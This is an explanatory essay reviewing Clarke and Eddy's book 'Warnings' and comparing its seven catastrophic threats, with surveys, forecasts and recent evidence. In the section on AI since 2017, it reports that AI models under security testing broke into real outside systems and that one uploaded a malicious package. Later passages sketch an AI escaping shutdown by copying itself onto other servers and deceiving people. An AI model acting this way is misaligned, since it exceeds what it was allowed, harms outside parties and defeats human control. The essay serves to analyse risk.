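Another poll available to Clarke and Eddy directly contradicts them. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 67.5 percent answered "in more than 25 years" and 25 percent answered "never". In Walsh's own survey, published just after the book, AI experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, robotics experts by 2065, and readers of a news website by 2039. The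 readers' date is almost exactly the one that Clarke and Eddy attributed to the experts.

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers whether the disputed argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 percent thought it likely, 21 percent gave it about even odds, and 50 percent thought it unlikely.

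The experts may have been wrong, and researchers have since moved toward earlier dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the year by which researchers expected a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also reconsidered. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the 2025 book, he recalls that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature".

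### What has happened to AI since 2017

AI systems now help to improve AI systems, which is the first step in Yudkowsky's argument. The best measurement comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

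The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A faster pace could still fall well short of an explosion. Suppose that AI capability doubles in a time *T*, and that each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* is less than 1, infinitely many doublings would take a total time of *T* / (1 − *k*). If the first doubling takes one year, the total is two years when *k* is 0.5 and ten years when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total time has no limit. Physical limits would stop any real system from doubling forever, but *k* still determines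 how much time people have to react. METR's finding suggests that *k* has recently been below 1 at one company. It could rise again as researchers use up the easier improvements.

Break-ins by AI models in 2026 are relevant to the claim that AI could take over networked systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

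These cases show that an AI system can get into computers that nobody meant it to touch. They are weaker evidence that it would pursue aims of its own against everyone's wishes, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires. The models were carrying out an assignment from their testers. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A reckless system could still do great harm if it controlled something important.

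Researchers can't use present systems to test whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, or whether an indifferent one could defeat them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

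The claim that nobody could add safeguards later is also untested. Kraus suggests that developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with weak systems proves little about the first one able to kill everyone, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus finds this persuasive only if there is a sharp break between the two kinds of system. A low *k* would make such a break more likely, because developers would have little time to learn from one generation before the next arrived.

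Yudkowsky has given up on solving the problem in time. In 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In the 2025 book, he and Soares call for a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus thinks their certainty is premature, though he considers even a small chance of extinction too high.

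### Connected infrastructure

Weiss, an engineer who specializes in the security of industrial control systems, confirmed on his blog that he is the expert in the chapter "The Engineer; The Internet of Everything". These systems let computers run physical machinery. Weiss's *Assuring Industrial Control System (ICS) Cyber Security* lists examples such as programmable controllers, smart meters and valves that operators can program remotely.

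In a typical system, a sensor measures something such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a pump or valve to correct any difference. An intruder who changes the target, or the controller's program, can make the machine run too fast, too hot or under too much pressure. If the intruder also falsifies the readings, the operators may not notice the problem until something breaks.

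Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, did this at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It targeted the controllers that set the speed of the plant's centrifuges, which normally ran at an electrical frequency of 1,064 hertz. The worm briefly raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz and, weeks later, cut it to 2 hertz, while the operators saw recordings of normal operation. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

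Attackers have sometimes done less damage than they could have. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again in late 2016. Clarke told The CyberWire (2019) that power engineers he had consulted said the Russians had enough control over the grid to destroy generators and transformers that would have taken months to replace.

Weiss applied the Cassandra coefficient to his own field in August 2017. In a passage quoted by NettedAutomation (2017), a blog about industrial automation, he reported more than 950 incidents, with over 1,000 deaths and $50 billion in direct damage. Not all of these were attacks. *Continuing misunderstandings about ICS cyber security*, published by Control Global, defines incidents to include non-malicious events, such as a fatal accident caused by a faulty signal. This definition makes sense to a safety engineer, because the harm is the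 same whether or not anyone intended it, but the total is a poor guide to what an enemy is likely to do.

Few of the cases are public, which Weiss blames on a lack of forensic tools and training. He says a security expert at a large company told him over dinner about a malicious attack on its facilities. The company had not documented it, and apparently no one else there knew. The story supports his complaint about secrecy, but it also shows why outsiders cannot verify his figures.

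The threat has grown since then, although the worst has not happened. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis. On December 29, 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They damaged controllers and cut the grid operators' communication with the sites, but the sites kept generating electricity.

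Weiss thinks defenders have concentrated on the wrong equipment. Discussing the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, he told ThreatConnect that network protection had improved, but that with sensors, actuators and drives "we've gone backward." The Polish attack fits his concern about field equipment, because the intruders disabled devices at the sites.

### Gene editing

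Unlike the book's other experts, Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped invent the technology she worries about. In 2012 she and the French microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier published their work on CRISPR-Cas9, a method for editing DNA. A scientist designs a short strand of RNA to match a chosen stretch of DNA. The RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to that spot, where it cuts the DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. If the scientist supplies a template, the cell can copy in a new sequence instead.

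Doctors can use CRISPR to treat a patient without changing the genes the patient's children inherit. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease. Editing an embryo is more controversial because the change can spread to every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, and pass to later generations.

Clarke reports that Doudna was afraid she might have become Dr. Frankenstein. proto.life's *What Keeps a CRISPR Creator Up at Night* (2017) describes a nightmare in which Adolf Hitler, with a pig's face, eagerly asked her about her invention. Clarke mentions biological weapons with no known antidote, aggressive super soldiers bred by North Korea or China, and a caste society in which some people are born to rule and others can do only menial work. He writes that he and Eddy "discussed with her" the super soldier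 scenario, so she may not have come up with it.

McCluskey thought these warnings sounded like Hollywood fantasy. The chapter opens with a clone army, and he could not tell whether readers should fear it because it would be powerful, because its lack of diversity would make it fragile, or just because it was unfamiliar. He granted that Doudna understood her technology better than the book's other experts understood theirs. He thought people largely agree about what CRISPR can do but are confused about what they want from it. He also disclosed that he owned stock in CRISPR companies, a financial interest that Clarke and Eddy, in their checklist, tell readers to look for in a critic.

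The biology supports part of his objection. Intelligence and athletic ability depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so nobody could create a super soldier by editing a few genes. Making a microbe more dangerous is more plausible, since a small genetic change can sometimes alter how a pathogen spreads or resists treatment.

Gene editing was misused soon after the book came out, though in a less dramatic way. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent the father from passing on the virus. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December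 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

Clarke warned that it was "not at all clear whose job" it was to decide which gene editing to allow and to enforce the decision. Governments have since filled some of the gap. China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, and most countries with rules on the subject prohibit using them to start a pregnancy. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such pregnancies.

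Noema's *The Humility of Bioscientists* (2026) argues that leading researchers such as Doudna have shown a caution that AI developers lack. In May 2025, three international organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. But later that year, the American startup Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could edit embryos safely enough to prevent inherited disease.

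## How superintelligence compares with the other six threats

Clarke did not originally want a chapter on AI. In his Big Think talk, he recalls telling Eddy that AI wasn't a problem because you can unplug a computer that acts up. "Obviously I didn't understand the issue," he says of that reaction. Eddy replied that Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others were worried about it. Clarke agreed to look for an expert, and they found Yudkowsky.

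### What the two authors have emphasized

In the opening chapter of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy promise to work out a Cassandra coefficient for each of the seven threats, and suggest that society attend to the scenarios "with the highest scores." The scores would rank the threats by how much attention they should get rather than by how dangerous they are. The reviews by McCluskey, Garber and Sinai (in The Washington Times, 2017) do not report the scores.

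In interviews the two men have stressed different threats. InsideHook reported in May 2017 that Eddy worried about many things, particularly a superintelligent computer that found no efficient purpose for humanity. Clarke talked more about sea-level rise. KQED's *California's Biggest Security Threat?* (2017) describes him warning at a cybersecurity conference that rising water could displace millions of people and that flood control could take money from the defense budget.

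That November an audience at MIT asked Clarke to rank the issues they should worry about. According to MIT News, he emphasized sea-level rise; the article gives no order for the other six. He relied partly on a wrong figure, saying that the sea could rise 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075, far faster than anything in Hansen's papers. The article also gives the consensus estimate for 2100 as 3 meters, probably a slip for three feet.

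Clarke's later work on AI has been closer to his own field. A podcast interview listed on Podbay about *The Fifth Domain*, his 2019 book with Robert Knake on cyber conflict, covers the uses of AI for attack and defense. He discussed AI and national security again in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Fireside Chat with Richard Clarke* (2024).

### The seven side by side

| Threat | Main evidence | Has it happened before? | Expert | Who would have to act | Main objection |
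|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Argument about how such a system would behave | No | Yudkowsky, self-taught co-founder of a research institute | AI companies; governments, by treaty | An intelligence explosion is unlikely, or developers could correct mistakes in time |
| Pandemics | Records of past outbreaks | Yes, often | Garrett, a journalist trained in immunology | Health authorities; the WHO | The warnings are vague or overdone |
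| Sea-level rise | Measurements, ancient shorelines, models | Yes, before civilization | Hansen, former head of a NASA institute | Nearly every government; coastal cities | Nobody has shown that ice loss will keep doubling quickly |
| Nuclear winter | Climate models and partial natural analogs | No | Robock, a climate scientist | Nuclear-armed states | Too little soot would reach the stratosphere |
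| Asteroid impact | Craters and telescope surveys | Yes, but no global disaster in recorded history | Morrison, a NASA planetary scientist | Space agencies | Other problems come first |
| Connected infrastructure | Incident records, mostly secret | Yes, on a limited scale | Weiss, a control-system engineer | Utilities, equipment makers, regulators | Outsiders cannot check his figures, which include accidents |
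| Gene editing | Laboratory results; speculation about misuse | Edited babies, yes; super soldiers, no | Doudna, co-inventor of CRISPR-Cas9 and a Nobel laureate since 2020 | National regulators | The scenarios resemble Hollywood fantasy |

Superintelligence has several of the features that Clarke and Eddy associate with neglect, but so do most of the other threats. Nuclear winter, like superintelligence, has never happened. Responsibility for dealing with sea-level rise is at least as scattered as responsibility for AI, although Clarke and Eddy's GeekWire commentary adds that AI is uniquely difficult because some of the work is covert and no international body can track it all. Asteroids differ from the other threats because Congress has given NASA a clear assignment.

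The evidence column separates AI from the other threats more sharply. Five of the experts could point to measurements of the hazard itself or of something physically similar. Yudkowsky could not, and Doudna could only in part. Clarke still counts her as data-driven when he goes through the checklist for Big Think, because she has "a wealth of data on CRISPR-Cas9 and what it can do." He also says that she is an expert, that her warning is new and sounds outlandish, and that it has no clear decision maker. However, her data are about the tool and can't be used to estimate how likely a government is to breed super soldiers with it.

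### The effect of films

Clarke thinks films are part of the reason people don't take these experts seriously. Audiences have already seen asteroid strikes, genetically engineered humans and computers that take over, so the real warnings sound like film plots. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said two bad Hollywood movies were among Morrison's major problems in getting people to listen.

The two best-known asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998 and evidently did not stop NASA from committing that year to search for large asteroids. Films may even help people take a warning seriously. When Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans about *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about abrupt climate change, he found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who had not. Worried people may have been more likely to see it, but the result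 is hard to reconcile with the idea that fiction simply makes people disbelieve a threat.

With AI, films may do more harm by giving people the wrong picture. Clarke and Eddy quote the AI programmer Keefe Roedersheimer, who told NPR in 2011 that the reality would be much worse than *The Terminator* because everybody would be dead before anyone could organize a resistance. Viewers of that film learn to look for a machine that hates people, but Yudkowsky is worried about one that has no feelings about them.

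### Does Yudkowsky meet the authors' own standard?

Yudkowsky does not fit Clarke's picture of a recognized, data-driven expert well. He has no university degree, though he had spent more than 15 years on the subject, and Clarke and Eddy call him "a divisive figure." He offered other experts an argument rather than data they could check, and half of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 doubted the part about an intelligence explosion.

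Endorsements from Gates, Musk and Hawking cannot make up for this. One item in the checklist, non-expert rejection, treats dismissal by people outside the field as a poor reason to doubt a warning, and by the same logic their support is a poor reason to believe one. The three men's fame also makes it odd to describe the danger as ignored. Clarke and Eddy wrongly call Hawking a Nobel laureate.

In Clarke's defense, he treated the famous names as a reason to look for an expert, not as proof that the expert was right. He says for every present-day case, he and Eddy started with the issue and then looked for someone warning about it.

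The best defense of Yudkowsky is that nobody can collect data on a superintelligence before one exists, and by then it may be too late to use the data. Hansen said much the same about the melting of Greenland's ice. A decision maker who insists on measurements of the disaster itself will never act in time on something unprecedented. Eddy told InsideHook a story that supports this. In the late 1990s, a man seeking asylum approached him in a bar abroad and described his country's work on biological weapons. American government specialists said the science did not yet allow it, but Eddy says it now does.

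This is a good reason not to dismiss Yudkowsky, but it doesn't make his warning as well supported as Hansen's. Scientists have measured the loss of ice and found the old shorelines, and they disagree mainly about how fast the sea will rise. They disagree about whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals at all. People who wrongly predict an unprecedented disaster can also say that proof will come too late. It helps to split the argument into steps and test the ones that can be tested on current systems, as METR did when it measured how much AI was speeding up AI research.

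Clarke would no longer need to rely on famous outsiders to support the warning about superintelligence. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement contains no data, but its signers know how the systems work.

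### AI in control of infrastructure

Clarke connects two of the seven threats in the Big Think talk. He says that if people put AI onto the networks that run critical infrastructure, in the worst case they could lose control of "the infrastructure of society."

This could happen without a break-in. Suppose a power company lets an AI system balance its grid because the system does it more cheaply than engineers. Over the years the engineers retire, and the grid comes to depend on decisions made too fast for anyone to check. If the system then begins to pursue the wrong goal, the company can still unplug it, but doing so would cut off its customers' electricity, so Clarke's first objection to the chapter fails here.

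In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI breaks in through the internet, and unplugging any one machine wouldn't stop it because it has copied itself onto other servers.

Trained operators and manual controls would help in the first case, and keeping equipment off the internet would help in the second. These precautions also protect against human hackers and ordinary faults, so a utility can justify them even if it has no opinion about superintelligence. They would help less against a system that persuaded an employee to give it access.

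In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research organization, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate overheating of the climate. They found no scenario in which it certainly would, but could not rule it out. The AI would need to be connected to important physical systems, to keep running without human maintenance, to deceive people and to have extinction as its objective. Yudkowsky would dispute the last requirement, since extinction is only a side effect in his scenario.

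### Ranking the threats by size

Ranking the threats by size would require multiplying the probability of each by the damage it would do. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, and the search for large ones has cut expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to about 100.

Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within a century. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss is 82 million × *p* deaths a year. This would equal the remaining risk from large asteroids if *p* were about 1 in 800,000. It would equal the toll of a pandemic that killed 15 million people once a century, an average of 150,000 a year, if *p* were about 1 in 550.

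Anyone who gives Yudkowsky's argument a slight chance of being right should therefore rank AI above asteroids. Whether AI also ranks above pandemics depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The method is also easy to abuse, because an invented threat to all of humanity will outrank a real one if its inventor persuades people that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

The most careful attempt to get such numbers is a tournament that Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. They asked specialists, and "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, to estimate risks up to 2100 and try to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates were:

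| Cause of catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1 percent | 12 percent |
| Nuclear war | 4 percent | 8 percent |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.8 percent | 3 percent |
| Natural pathogen | 0.85 percent | 1 percent |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 0.05 percent | 0.09 percent |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of catastrophe, while the AI specialists gave AI a higher probability than the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, with the superforecasters putting the chance at 0.38 percent and the specialists at 3 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. Many of the specialists had ties to organizations already concerned about extinction, which may have raised their estimates.

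In 2025 the institute checked some of the short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less about the speed of AI progress, but the institute found no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected.

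RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), led by Henry Willis, followed a 2022 law that required the US government to assess such risks. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, a list that overlaps heavily with the one in *Warnings*. The report compared likelihood, consequences and the quality of the evidence instead of combining them into one score, and concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It treated AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. Counting AI as a separate item may therefore understate its importance, and adding up all the items may count some deaths twice.

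### The National Warning Office

Clarke and Eddy end by proposing a National Warning Office in the White House to look for coming disasters and coordinate the agencies that would deal with them. According to Sinai, they want similar arrangements in government departments and companies. Once experts have tested a warning, officials would choose among surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention.

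These responses suit some threats better than others. Surveillance works well for asteroids, whose paths are predictable decades ahead. A coastal city can hedge by leaving room to raise its sea wall as measurements come in. If Yudkowsky is right, surveillance of AI would not give officials enough time, and they would have to choose prevention while the evidence was still weak. But if they chose prevention and he was wrong, they would give up large benefits for nothing. The office would therefore need some idea of how likely his scenario is.

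History also gives some reason to doubt that a warning office would be enough. Clarke says that the post of national warning officer grew out of the inquiry into Pearl Harbor, and that Charlie Allen, in 1990, was the first holder to issue a warning of war. The government had created the post and appointed a capable man, but it did not act on his warning, which was correct. McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor, thinks a warning office would be cheap enough to try, but the book gives him little hope that it would make much difference.

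To overcome disbelief, Clarke recommends tabletop exercises in which officials play themselves during an imaginary crisis, with fake news broadcasts. He says they usually come out asking how to prevent the crisis. Such an exercise could make superintelligence feel real to people who think of it as a film plot. It would be just as convincing if the threat were a false alarm, so officials should test the evidence first.

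Writing in *PRISM*, Garber is surprised that Clarke and Eddy, both former National Security Council officials, don't explain how to weigh the new threats against those from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which already take up most of senior officials' time. He adds that the agencies working on the new threats are short of money, and that budgets usually follow political power and incentives.

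An answer Clarke gave in 2018 illustrates the difficulty. In *Former cyber and counter terrorism expert talks about how threats are identified*, the radio reporter Ben Thorp asked him what else people should be paying attention to but were not. Clarke said he was bothered that China and Russia were pushing the United States aside in one region after another, and he chose none of the seven threats in his book.
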